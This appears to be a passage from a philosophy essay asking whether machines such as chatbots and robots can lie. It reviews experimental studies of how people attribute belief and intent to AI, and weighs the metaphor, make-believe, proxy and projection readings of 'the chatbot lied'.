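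People may also make different guesses about a machine's beliefs than about a person's. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 participants judged replies that did not fit the remark before them, some believing that the replies came from an AI and others that they came from a human. They attributed the odd reply to a misunderstanding 455 times when they believed the speaker was an AI and 177 times when they believed it was a human. If something similar happened in the hotel, the machine might get fewer accusations of lying only because more people thought it had made a mistake. Unless researchers ask about belief, they could easily mistake this for a difference in what "lie" means when applied to machines.

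Asking people directly whether a robot has beliefs may not reveal whether they attribute beliefs to it. Kneer cites a 2019 study by Banks in which people reasoned about robots much as they do about humans in standard tests of mind-reading, but were unwilling to say outright that robots have minds. A participant might therefore rely on a belief of Ken the robot to decide that it lied, then deny that it believed anything. An indirect question could detect this. For example, participants could be asked where Ken will send a colleague who urgently needs the manager's signature and asks where to find her. Someone who answers "to her office" is treating Ken as having registered that she is there, even if they deny that robots have minds.

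It would make sense to ask two separate questions about Ken's aim, whether Ken was trying to make the guest believe something false and whether Ken deceived the guest intentionally, because Wiegmann and Rutschmann found that people answer these differently. Half of the participants should get the questions about Ken's mind before the question about lying, in case answering one affects the other.

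#### What each side should expect

The two clauses lead to different predictions about which of these false statements people will call lies.

| The log shows that the manager is | Aim to mislead? | If lying requires belief and intent | If it requires only belief | If it requires neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Yes | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| In | No | Not a lie | Lie | Lie |
| No entry | Yes | Depends on wording | Depends on wording | Lie |
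| No entry | No | Not a lie | Depends on wording | Lie |
| Out | Yes | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| Out | No | Not a lie | Not a lie | Unclear |

When Ken has no information, the prediction depends on whether a liar must believe the statement is false or merely not believe it is true. Isenberg's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that the liar "does not believe it", and a speaker with no view meets that condition. So if people called Ken a liar when the log had no entry, a defender of the belief clause could adopt Isenberg's wording. The defender would find it much harder to explain why people called Ken a liar for repeating what the log showed.

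The last row is unclear for anyone who drops both clauses, because they still need a way to tell a lie from an honest mistake. They might appeal to the machine's purpose, as in Smith's definition, or accept that a machine lies whenever it tells someone a falsehood. They should say which before seeing the results.

These predictions are the same for the human and the machine. A mixed position is that a human needs a belief and an intention to lie but a machine does not. Its defenders should expect the human's results to match the third column and the machine's the last one. This is the only outcome in which asking about machines would show something that asking about people could not.

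Step 2, though, requires more than people calling the machine a liar in the lower rows, because they might assume that it secretly knew better. It depends on the share of each group who say that Ken lied and also say that Ken had no such belief, or no such aim. Researchers should calculate this share from everyone in the group. If they included only participants who denied the belief, the groups would no longer be comparable despite random assignment, because participants' opinions about robots would affect who was included.

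#### How many people it would take

Suppose that 15% of people call the human a liar while denying that he meant to deceive, which is near the top of the range in the hotel experiment, and that the true figure for the machine is twice as high. A common standard is that a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. These two choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group:

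n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

A slightly more exact formula gives 121 people per group, so about 120 would be enough. The design has twelve groups, six for the human and six for the machine, which makes 1,440 people. Kneer excluded about one in six participants, and at that rate researchers would need to recruit around 1,725.

That is a large but not extravagant survey. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 15% versus 20%, would take about 900 people in each group, or nearly 11,000 in all. Researchers with less money could drop the versions in which Ken wants to mislead the guest and keep the six in which he doesn't. Of these, the two with no entry in the log are closest to an ordinary chatbot error. If participants called the human careless and the machine a liar in those stories, while denying that either of them believed or wanted anything relevant,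 step 2 would have the support it now lacks.

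## Do people mean it literally?

A driver whose car runs out of petrol may say that the fuel gauge lied, which is a metaphor. A child at a puppet show may shout that the crocodile is lying, as part of a game of make-believe. A tourist whose promised sea view turns out to be a car park may say that the brochure lied, meaning that whoever wrote it lied. None of these people is confused, and nobody would change the definition of lying to include gauges, puppets and brochures.

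Step 3 is the claim that people are doing none of these things when they say a machine lied. If they are doing any of them, their answers don't count against the belief clause or the intent clause. The puppet and the brochure even fit the standard definition, since the crocodile in the game knows who stole the sausages, and someone at the hotel knew about the car park.

### Metaphor

No experiment seems to have tested whether "the robot lied" is a metaphor. The closest one is about knowledge. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States and kept 513 after an attention check and a minimum response time. The participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial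 intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and what followed was either a dry season in which many people fell ill or a rainy one in which nobody did.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater. The next screen showed the story again, and they rated four descriptions of his state of mind: he knew, he "knew" (in quotation marks), he had information, and he was aware. Stuart and Kneer reasoned that people who had spoken metaphorically about the robot would now prefer the more cautious wordings. But the ratings differed only slightly between wordings, and the pattern did not differ significantly between the robot, the human and the company (p = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute real knowledge to the robot. Describing this result in his paper on lying, Kneer writes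 that most people "refused" to downgrade knowledge to a metaphor. That suggests they had to choose between the wordings, but they could agree with all four.

This test may not have been able to detect a metaphor. Half of the participants had read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so they could reject "knew" only by contradicting the story. Participants could also agree that Jarvis had information without taking back "knew", because anyone who knows something has information about it. The quotation marks don't seem to have worked as intended. If readers had taken them to mean "not really", they should have disagreed that the human employee "knew", since he really did know, but the wording made little difference for him either. Perhaps many participants overlooked the marks or took them for emphasis.

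The results for the company are also hard to interpret, because people often say that a company knew about a danger when they mean that some of its staff did. If participants judged the robot and the company alike, they may have meant literally that both knew, as Stuart and Kneer believe, or they may have spoken equally loosely about both.

One result suggests that some participants did speak loosely. When Jarvis knew the risk and people fell ill, participants gave the robot lower ratings for knowledge than the human (p = 0.027). When the rain prevented any harm, the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.91). The weather cannot change what a robot knew when it spread the fertilizer. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once people have been hurt, participants look for a human who can answer for it, and so play down what the robot knew. If so, some people drop the claim that a robot knows things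 when that claim becomes inconvenient. The result may be due to chance, though, because it is a single comparison from an analysis that found no significant interaction for knowledge overall.

Even a perfect version of this test would not show whether people mean it literally when they say a machine lied. "My phone knows where I am" is an everyday remark that commits the speaker to very little, whereas "My phone lied to me" is an accusation, and people may be more careful about making it, or more inclined to exaggerate.

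Mikalonytė and Kneer's study of AI art gives step 3 some support. People accepted a machine's work as art without attributing the matching intentions to the machine and, as Stuart and Kneer report, without regarding it as an artist. If they meant "art" literally, they were using a word that many would have expected to require an intention. People might likewise call a chatbot's sentence a lie while denying that the chatbot is a liar. Kneer's question, "Did Ken lie?", could not reveal this because it was about what the speaker did. A researcher could easily add "Was Ken's statement a lie?"

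### Make-believe

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, try to explain why people talk to robots and return their greetings while knowing that they are machines. They argue that people treat a robot as a depiction, like a puppet or a statue. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, a statue, and a young man preparing to fight Goliath, and a visitor who points at it and says "that" can mean any of the three. Honda's robot Asimo is likewise a machine, a prop in the shape of a person, and a character who likes to kick footballs. Someone who plays football with Asimo pretends to play with the character while remaining aware of the machine.

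On this view, "Ken lied" is about the character, while "Ken needs a new battery" is about the machine. Clark and Fischer discuss a study in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie. These answers are hard to reconcile if "Robovie" means the same thing in both questions, but the participants may have been thinking of the character in the first and the machine in the second.

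People differ in whether they treat a robot as a social partner. Clark and Fischer describe a robot receptionist in a university building that visitors questioned by typing. About half of the visitors greeted it first, and they were also more polite and more willing to make small talk. The others went straight to their question, as they would at an information kiosk. If the robot gave both groups a wrong room number, those who had greeted it might say that it lied, while the others might say that it was out of date. A survey that reported only the overall percentage of people who said the robot lied would miss this difference.

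In one of several replies published with the article, Yochanan Bigman, Nicholas Surdel and Melissa Ferguson argue that people understand robots through the same mental processes they use for other people, by attributing traits to them. They accept that people sometimes treat a robot as a depiction, but suggest that people may do so less as robots appear to have more of a mind, though nobody has tested this. *Autonomous social robots are real in the mind's eye of many* (2023), another reply, rejects the assumption that people cannot think of robots, rightly or wrongly, as autonomous social agents. A third, by Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar, points out that some people's emotions towards robots move them to act in a way that emotions about fiction usually do not. Theatregoers may be horrified when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but they don't call an ambulance. Blatter and Weber-Guskar think the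 depiction theory can accommodate this difference, but it is a difficulty for any claim that people are only pretending.

Clark and Fischer's theory is about people who meet robots, whereas Kneer's participants only read about one. The human Ken was as fictional as the robot, so all the participants were answering questions about a fictional world. People can still use words literally when they talk about fiction. A reader who says that Hamlet killed Polonius is using "killed" in its ordinary sense. The question is whether, within the story, the robot really thinks or only depicts someone who thinks. Kneer wrote outright that Ken "thinks", so readers had little reason to assume the robot was only depicting a thinker.

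Mallory's fictionalism fits chatbots better. He distinguishes make-believe done for its own sake from make-believe that helps people learn about real things. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot does not believe that Italy is a boot, but the listener learns where Crotone is. Similarly, "The chatbot lied about that court ruling" could tell a colleague that no such ruling exists and that the chatbot presented it as real, without committing the speaker to any view about the chatbot's mind.

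Mallory's main example is Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional. Mallory disagrees, because a rational person can imagine that a program is intelligent while believing that it is not. The secretary's request doesn't show who was right, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them.

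Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that Mallory's theory leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. They think advanced chatbots really are closer to having human linguistic abilities. This is a good objection to a theory of what chatbots are, but it doesn't show whether their users are pretending, because people can play make-believe with almost anything, including another person. Mallory also limited his theory to the chatbots of his time and allowed that later systems might have intentions.

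### Saying it without believing it

People can also use a word literally in a sentence they don't believe. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" might have, ranging from calculated pretence to bizarre delusion. They differ mainly in whether the speaker treats the claim as true in their own reasoning, and in how readily they would give it up. Peters does not discuss lying, but most of his categories apply just as well to people who say that an AI lied.

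| Attitude | Who might say "the chatbot lied" | What would give them away |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | A company advertising fact-checking software | It withdraws the claim as soon as someone objects |
| Conformist affirmation | A survey participant who thinks "yes" is the expected answer | They answer differently when "no" seems to be expected |
| Allegiance affirmation | A member of a group that opposes AI, showing support for the others | They repeat it within the group but don't act on it elsewhere |
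| Imaginative affirmation | A user who enjoys treating the chatbot as a shady character | They also believe that it cannot lie |
| Acceptance | A careful user who adopts it as a working rule and checks everything | They rely on it in decisions but won't say that it is true |
| In-between belief | A user who sincerely says it but reacts as if to a malfunction | Their words and their reactions point in different directions |
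| Belief | A user who is convinced that it lied | They reason and plan on the basis that it did |

Peters further divides beliefs by how well they respond to evidence. These distinctions matter to whether people are mistaken about machines, which is a separate question from whether they speak literally.

The attitudes in the upper rows are a problem for surveys. Peters mentions research on Americans who said that Barack Obama was the Antichrist, apparently to show support for conservatism and not because they believed it. They used the word literally, but their answers wouldn't help a theologian learn what an Antichrist is. Similarly, a participant who says "yes, Ken lied" to give the expected answer may understand "lied" literally and still provide no evidence about what counts as a lie. Step 3 therefore has to mean that people speak both literally and sincerely.

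The software developer Simon Willison has defended deliberately using the word "lie" loosely. He asked which of two messages would be more effective. One was simply "ChatGPT will lie to you". The other was an explanation that ChatGPT hallucinates rather than lies, because lying implies intent, that "hallucinates" is also too human a word, and that even "confabulates", a psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with falsehoods that one believes, may not be right. His point is that nobody remembers the warning by the end of the second message.

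Willison spells out the objection to "lie" himself. He recommends the word for its effect on the listener, which brings his case close to what Peters calls acceptance. A user who treats "ChatGPT will lie to me" as a working rule will sensibly check its references. But the same rule might lead them to ask what ChatGPT is trying to hide, which is probably a waste of time when it has invented a reference. The warning also depends on the ordinary meaning of "lie", which alarms people more than "make mistakes" because they associate lying with someone who knows better. So Willison's usage gives no reason to think that the ordinary concept has lost its belief clause, even if many people talk as he does.

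### Shorthand for the people behind the machine

Williams and Bayne retell an example by the philosopher Philip Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, where one party makes a statement through another. Suppose the father has told her to promise payment on Friday and to say he has the money, though he knows he doesn't. If she believes him, she has not lied to the shopkeeper, but her father has.

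Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give a reason to look for a human speaker behind an AI system. They argue that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it. They think language models tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. As Williams and Bayne explain, the sanction is a loss of credibility, which has to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong temperature. It responds to complaints but has nothing to lose. If chatbots are like this thermometer, they cannot assert anything themselves, so on most accounts they cannot lie, though people can still use them to make assertions by proxy.

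The shorthand reading works well when somebody has decided what the machine should say. Suppose an airline instructs its chatbot to tell passengers that they cannot have a refund, although the airline knows that they can. A passenger who says "the chatbot lied to me" may well mean that the airline lied. The passenger would be right, because the airline believed the statement was false and wanted passengers to believe it, which meets the standard definition of lying.

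Treating a chatbot as a proxy for the company that built it works badly when the chatbot has made up a court ruling. Nobody at the company believed the chatbot's claim was false, because nobody there had seen it. Williams and Bayne raise this as a general objection to treating chatbots as proxies, since in a typical conversation it is not clear whom the chatbot speaks for. The company may have been careless, or may have exaggerated how reliable its product is, but it did not lie about the ruling. A lawyer who says that the chatbot lied about it must therefore be wrong about the company or mean something else.

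Williams and Bayne also describe Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script is a channel for another person's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom makes their own assertions about what the person they represent believes, and can be blamed for getting this wrong. Ken the robot seems closer to the spokesperson, because in the story nobody gives him the words and he makes his own decisions. If readers took him for a spokesperson, "Ken lied" was not shorthand, and they must have thought he had whatever abilities a spokesperson needs.

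People who say a machine deceived them may mean it literally even if they hold the company responsible. Clark and Fischer give the example of Susan, who works in a bakery and cheats a customer. The customer would blame Susan but hold the bakery legally responsible, and nobody would conclude from this that Susan did not cheat. Similarly, the ChatGPT users who held its designers responsible for misleading output might still say that ChatGPT itself misled them. Rosero and colleagues found that most people named a second deceiver only in the story about the rental house, which fits equally well whether people are speaking literally or in shorthand.

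Some people may not fit any of these descriptions. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have only some of the abilities that assertion requires, or have them only in part. They compare them with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. It's hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, and it may be equally hard to say whether a chatbot has lied. Many ordinary people seem comfortable with such in-between answers. When researchers asked the children who had met Robovie whether it was a living being, 38% wouldn't commit to yes or no, and one said that it was "half living, half not". Kneer's participants couldn't give in-between answers because the questions were yes-or-no.

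### How to tell the difference

The simplest approach is to ask people to choose a paraphrase. After saying that a chatbot lied about a court ruling, participants would pick the sentence closest to what they meant: "It lied, in the ordinary sense of the word", "It gave false information, and 'lied' is just a way of putting it", "I was treating it as a character", or "The people behind it lied". Unlike Stuart and Kneer's ratings, this would force a choice. The survey should also include the fuel gauge, the puppet, the brochure and a human liar. If participants did not choose the figurative paraphrase for the gauge and the literal one for the human, the results for the chatbot would be unreliable.

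However, people may not know how they were thinking. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people's reports of how they make sense of a robot may be incomplete or inaccurate. Someone who was half pretending might choose "in the ordinary sense" because it sounds more definite.

Researchers could also challenge the answer by asking, "Did it really lie?" The driver would immediately admit that the gauge was only broken, while someone who meant the accusation literally should be more reluctant to withdraw it. But a challenge also suggests which answer the researcher wants. Researchers could therefore give half of the participants who said that the chatbot lied the opposite prompt, "So it was more than a mistake?", and should give everyone the same challenges about a human. If people back down just as often when the speaker is human, their backing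 down isn't evidence that they mean "lie" less literally when they talk about machines.

A third approach is to see what people infer. If a colleague lied about a ruling, then the colleague knew or believed something else, and their next answer deserves suspicion even on a subject they know well. Better access to legal records would not have prevented the lie, though it might have prevented a mistake. Researchers could ask participants which remedy they would choose for the chatbot, and whether they would warn a friend about its honesty or only about its accuracy. Kneer's questions about intent and blame were already tests of this kind, and most of his participants said that the robot intended to deceive the guest. Nobody would say that about a fuel gauge, so they were probably not all using "lied" as a simple metaphor.

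Make-believe is harder to rule out, because people who are pretending can draw the same inferences as people who mean what they say. A child at a puppet show will say that the crocodile wanted to trick everyone. To detect pretence, researchers need questions whose answers have consequences outside it. For example, they could tell participants either that the chatbot has since received the correct records or that it had them all along, and then let them bet part of their payment on whether its next answer will be true. People who were only pretending should bet according to how they think the machine works, whatever they have just said about its character.

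These tests sharpen the conflict between steps 2 and 3, because most of the inferences that distinguish a literal lie from a metaphorical one are about what the speaker knew or wanted. The best evidence for step 3 is therefore also evidence against step 2. A defender of the argument needs a sign of literal use that doesn't depend on what the machine knew or wanted. The most promising sign would be that people call the chatbot a liar, deny that it knew or wanted anything, and still refuse to retract the accusation when someone points out that they would retract it for the gauge.

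## Are people projecting human minds onto machines?

Someone can mean "the chatbot lied" literally and still be wrong about the chatbot. According to the projection objection, humanlike speech leads people to credit machines with beliefs and intentions the machines lack. If so, step 4 is false, because people who call a machine a liar are mistaken about the machine.

The hotel story is a poor test of whether people project human minds onto machines, because readers were right that the robot in the story had a belief. At most, they projected the intention to deceive. Projection is a more serious objection to applying their judgments to real chatbots.

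### Why people might see a mind where there is none

Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that people evolved to detect other agents too readily, because failing to notice a lion in the grass is far more dangerous than suspecting one that isn't there. They describe an experiment in which people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, although there were none. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but their expectations mattered most. Those who believed they had a 95% chance of meeting someone reported more beings than those who believed the chance was 5%.

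Language seems to be an especially strong cue. In another study that Reinecke and colleagues describe, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back as if taking its turn. When the box then turned left or right, the infants followed its "gaze", as they do with people but not with inanimate objects. Chatbots converse far better than the box did, so they may give people an even stronger cue.

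Kneer's readers read only one line of the robot's speech, but he had told them to expect the robot to have a mind, much as the researchers told some of the walkers to expect company.

People don't always believe what these cues suggest. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents while acknowledging that the agents lack them. This is a little like an optical illusion in which one line still looks longer than another after the viewer has measured both and found them equal. Only people who still believe, on reflection, that the agents have these states are making the mistake the objection depends on.

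### What a short video changed

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such attributions depend on what people have heard about language models. In November 2024 they recruited American adults with little knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. The videos had the same narrator and each lasted less than five minutes. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, another as tools, with tips on using them, and the third as social companions.

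Afterwards, 470 participants rated how capable current models were of 40 things, including remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups by which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Average rating | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
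| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference to any of the groups. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and found the same pattern.

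These results give the projection objection some support, since the models were the same whichever video people watched. But the companion video did more than supply humanlike cues. Its narrator calls language models "social and intelligent beings" and compares talking to one with talking to a close friend who "truly cares about you". Participants who believed this were trusting a bad source, which is a different mistake from seeing a mind in fluent speech. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned. That doesn't rule out trust in the narrator as the explanation, because anyone who accepts that a machine cares about them can reasonably infer that it has intentions too.

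The machine video is a problem for the version of the objection that people attribute minds to chatbots because they don't know how chatbots work. If that were true, an explanation of next-word prediction should lower their ratings. The emotional ratings had little room to fall, but the cognitive ratings had plenty and did not change. Perhaps five minutes was too short, or perhaps participants saw no conflict between predicting words and knowing things.

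In the follow-up, participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta, which contradicted itself in half of its answers. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). People's attributions may therefore depend on what a system does as well as on what others say about it. Nobody used a reliable version of Theta, though, so the contradictions may not have been the cause.

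### People are selective about what they attribute

People attribute some mental capacities to machines more readily than others, rather than projecting a whole human mind. "Having intentions" and "holding beliefs" fell into the group that Chen and colleagues call emotional, which got low ratings even from people who had watched the companion video. In the follow-up, five capacities from that group, including these two, averaged 2.19 out of 7, while five cognitive capacities, including "knowing things" and "remembering things", averaged 5.22.

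Rating a system high for knowing and low for believing is odd, because philosophers usually hold that someone who knows something also believes it. Participants may have taken "knowing things" to mean storing information and "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions. If so, a survey could find, only because of its wording, that people think a chatbot lacks the beliefs that lying requires.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found a similar divide. In the summer of 2024 they asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. States connected with intelligence, such as knowing, planning and deciding, averaged 59, while those connected with experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness, averaged 12. On a separate question about consciousness, 43% chose the lowest rating.

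The same people also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time. When it conflicted with their answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. The study is correlational, so people may have followed the advice because they thought ChatGPT was intelligent, or a general confidence in AI may have led them both to rate it as intelligent and to follow its advice.

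Colombatto and colleagues did not ask about lying, but their results affect what someone must show to argue that people are projecting human minds onto machines. A liar needs to have some information, say something different, and usually aim at a result. These abilities are closer to knowing and planning than to fear or happiness. Most people don't think ChatGPT has feelings, and proving that it has none would not settle whether it can lie.

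### A cause does not make a judgment false

People may attribute an intention to a chatbot because it says "I" and apologises politely, but the chatbot may still have one. Similarly, if a woman suspects her business partner of stealing from the firm because she has disliked him since school, he may still have stolen the money.

The projection objection is stronger as an objection to using these attributions as evidence. Suppose that people would attribute an intention to deceive to 90% of the chatbots that had one and to 80% of those that did not. Before asking anybody, a researcher thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a certain chatbot has such an intention. After hearing that people attribute one to it, the researcher should raise that estimate only to about 22%:

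(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without another way to tell which chatbots have intentions. But the closer the two rates are, the weaker the public's opinion is as evidence.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a way to investigate whether people are projecting consciousness onto machines. Researchers would vary the outward signs of consciousness, for example by removing first-person pronouns, and check whether anything in the system had changed when people's attributions did. The same test would work for intentions. If people accused a chatbot of deceiving them when it wrote "I checked the ruling" but not when it wrote "ruling checked", the pronoun would be prompting the accusation. That still wouldn't show which group was wrong, because people who saw no pronoun might have overlooked a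 real intention.

### When would the attribution be correct?

Anyone who says that people are wrong about a machine needs an account of what would make them right. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine common arguments that language models have no mental states. These arguments mostly concern how the models came about and how they work, not the psychology of their users. For example, a sceptic may say that we don't need beliefs to explain a model's answers because it only predicts the next word.

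Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one about prediction is better. Often they don't compete. A neurologist can use nerve signals to explain why a man reached for a glass of water, and it will still be true that he wanted a drink. The explanation about prediction is also uninformative, since it fits whatever a model writes. By contrast, further tests could refute the claim that a model can keep track of what other people believe.

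They concede that the sceptic has a better case about reports of feelings. Developers train models on huge amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could produce similar descriptions without feeling anything. A chatbot's confession that it lied deserves similar caution, because the chatbot may be wrong about itself. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a version of Anthropic's model Claude that ran a small shop in the company's office and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, though it had no body.

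Grzankowski and colleagues favour an undemanding account of belief. On one such account, a system believes something if it has an internal state with that content, and the state plays the part that beliefs play in everyday explanations of behaviour. Imagine that an airline's chatbot tells passengers that their tickets are non-refundable, but correctly sets money aside for refunds when it prepares the accounts. Something in the system carries the information that refunds are due and guides what it does, and that could be a belief in this sense. To intend to deceive, the chatbot would also have to represent what the passenger believes and aim to change it. Grzankowski and colleagues don't discuss that case, but they think models plausibly learn to represent human states of mind during training.

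They do not claim that this is all there is to human belief, so a critic can say that lying requires the richer, human kind. The critic would then have to say what is missing. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* mentions an account on which people find evidence against their beliefs unpleasant. Language models probably fail that condition, but it seems irrelevant to lying. A fraudster who was untroubled by contrary evidence would still be lying to his customers.

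According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it is a good way to explain and predict what it does. People can still be wrong about a machine's mind on this view, because the beliefs and goals they attribute to it may predict its behavior badly. Someone who took ELIZA for a sympathetic listener, for example, would expect it to remember a bereavement and treat the subject gently, and would soon be disappointed.

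*Three frameworks for AI mentality* is sympathetic to attributing limited beliefs and desires to language models, and applies a similar standard to deliberate deceit. Calling a model deliberately deceitful is appropriate if the description captures a stable pattern of behaviour across different situations, but not if it is based on a single odd exchange. By this standard, a chatbot that once made up a court ruling has not deceived anybody deliberately. The airline's chatbot might have, if it misled passengers whenever a refund was at stake and told the truth otherwise.

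Philosophers who take beliefs to be particular structures inside the mind will not accept that behaviour alone settles whether a machine has beliefs. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its working definition because the field has not settled how far it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) warns that researchers too can project, since studies of deceptive statements risk reading an intention to deceive into a model's behaviour. So it would be premature either to call the public's attributions errors or to rely on them.

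### Wrong about the machine, right about the word

Even if the projection objection is correct and people are wrong to attribute intentions to chatbots, they may still understand what lying is. A guest who takes a wax apple from a bowl and says "this apple looks good" is wrong about the object. They called it an apple because they thought it was a fruit, so their mistake doesn't show that apples can be made of wax. They will stop calling it an apple once they bite into it.

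If people say "it lied" because they think the machine meant to deceive them, they are making the same kind of mistake. The objection then undermines the claim that machines lie but supports the intent clause, because people are applying "lie" as the clause requires.

There are four possibilities when someone sincerely calls a machine's statement a lie.

| | The machine intended to deceive | The machine did not intend to deceive |
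|---|---|---|
| **The person thinks it did** | The person is right about the machine, which may have lied by the standard definition. This is no evidence against the intent clause. | The person is wrong about the machine, like the guest with the wax apple. This is no evidence against the intent clause either. |
| **The person thinks it did not** | The person is wrong about the machine but calls the statement a lie without seeing an intention. This is evidence against the intent clause. | The person is right about the machine and still calls the statement a lie. This is evidence against the intent clause and a possible example of a lie without intent. |

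To learn about the word "lie" from a person's answer, we need to know what that person thinks the machine intended. Whether the person is right about the machine's intentions affects only whether this particular machine lied, so Step 4 matters less to the argument than it first appears.

The same reasoning applies to belief. If someone calls a chatbot a liar because they think it knew the truth, their judgment gives no reason to drop the belief clause, whether or not the chatbot did know.

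However, even if people think a chatbot meant to mislead them, that may not be why they call its statement a lie. A user might feel cheated, decide that the chatbot lied, and only then suppose that it meant to. Even this would suggest that people expect liars to intend to mislead, though perhaps with exceptions. To test whether the accusation depends on the supposed intention, researchers could tell people who had accused a chatbot of lying about a court ruling that it had no aim of misleading anyone, then ask again whether it had lied. If people changed their answer, that would suggest they had called the statement a lie because they thought the chatbot meant to mislead. If they accepted the correction but still said it had lied, that would be evidence against the intent clause.

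The comparison with the apple is limited because a botanist can say whether something is an apple, but there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot intends anything. People disagree about what "intend" means as well as about chatbots. Grzankowski and colleagues treat the widespread habit of attributing mental states to language models as evidence about what our words for those states mean, although other evidence can outweigh it. They compare this with the word "plant". Scientists corrected ordinary usage when they ruled that kelp is not a plant, but they still relied on ordinary usage to work out roughly which kind of thing the word refers to.

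It is therefore hard to use lay judgments to argue for removing the intent clause. If people's willingness to say that machines lie is evidence about what lying is, their willingness to say that machines intend things should be evidence about what intending is. Most of Kneer's participants said both about the same robot. If we accept both answers, the robot lied to the guest and intended to deceive her, as the standard definition requires. To get a lie without an intention, we would have to accept the first answer and reject the second, and the projection objection gives no reason to reject only one.

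## How much can ordinary usage reveal about what lying is?

Even if people call machines liars, mean it literally and are right about the machines, any conclusion about lying still depends on step 5, the claim that competent literal use of a word reveals what the concept behind it requires. Research on human lying is the best place to test that claim, because experimenters have asked people about human liars since at least 1981 and have argued at length about what the answers mean.

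### Why definitions depend on examples

A homeowner wakes in the night, wonders whether there are burglars downstairs and shouts, "I'm bringing my rifle down there." He has no rifle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers use this case against the requirement that a liar address another person, since there may be nobody there to address. The case refutes the requirement only if the homeowner lied, and learning more about him wouldn't settle that, because we already know what he said, what he believed and what he was trying to do. To decide whether "lie" is the right word, philosophers usually rely on their own judgment as speakers of the language.

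This method cannot settle a dispute when philosophers disagree about the examples, because neither side has anything further to appeal to. Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated and knows that the dean knows it. The student denies cheating because the dean will punish him only if he confesses. Carson says that the student lies, and concludes that lying does not require an intention to deceive. A defender of this requirement can reply that the denial is a lie only in the way that a decoy duck is a duck.

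Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* (2013), worry that philosophical training and loyalty to a theory have distorted judgments about lying. They therefore surveyed speakers "unfettered by theoretical bias". They trust these speakers mainly because people could hardly communicate without a mostly correct sense of how to use common words. They add that surveying the public about lying makes sense because lying is part of social life, whereas a survey about aluminium would be pointless.

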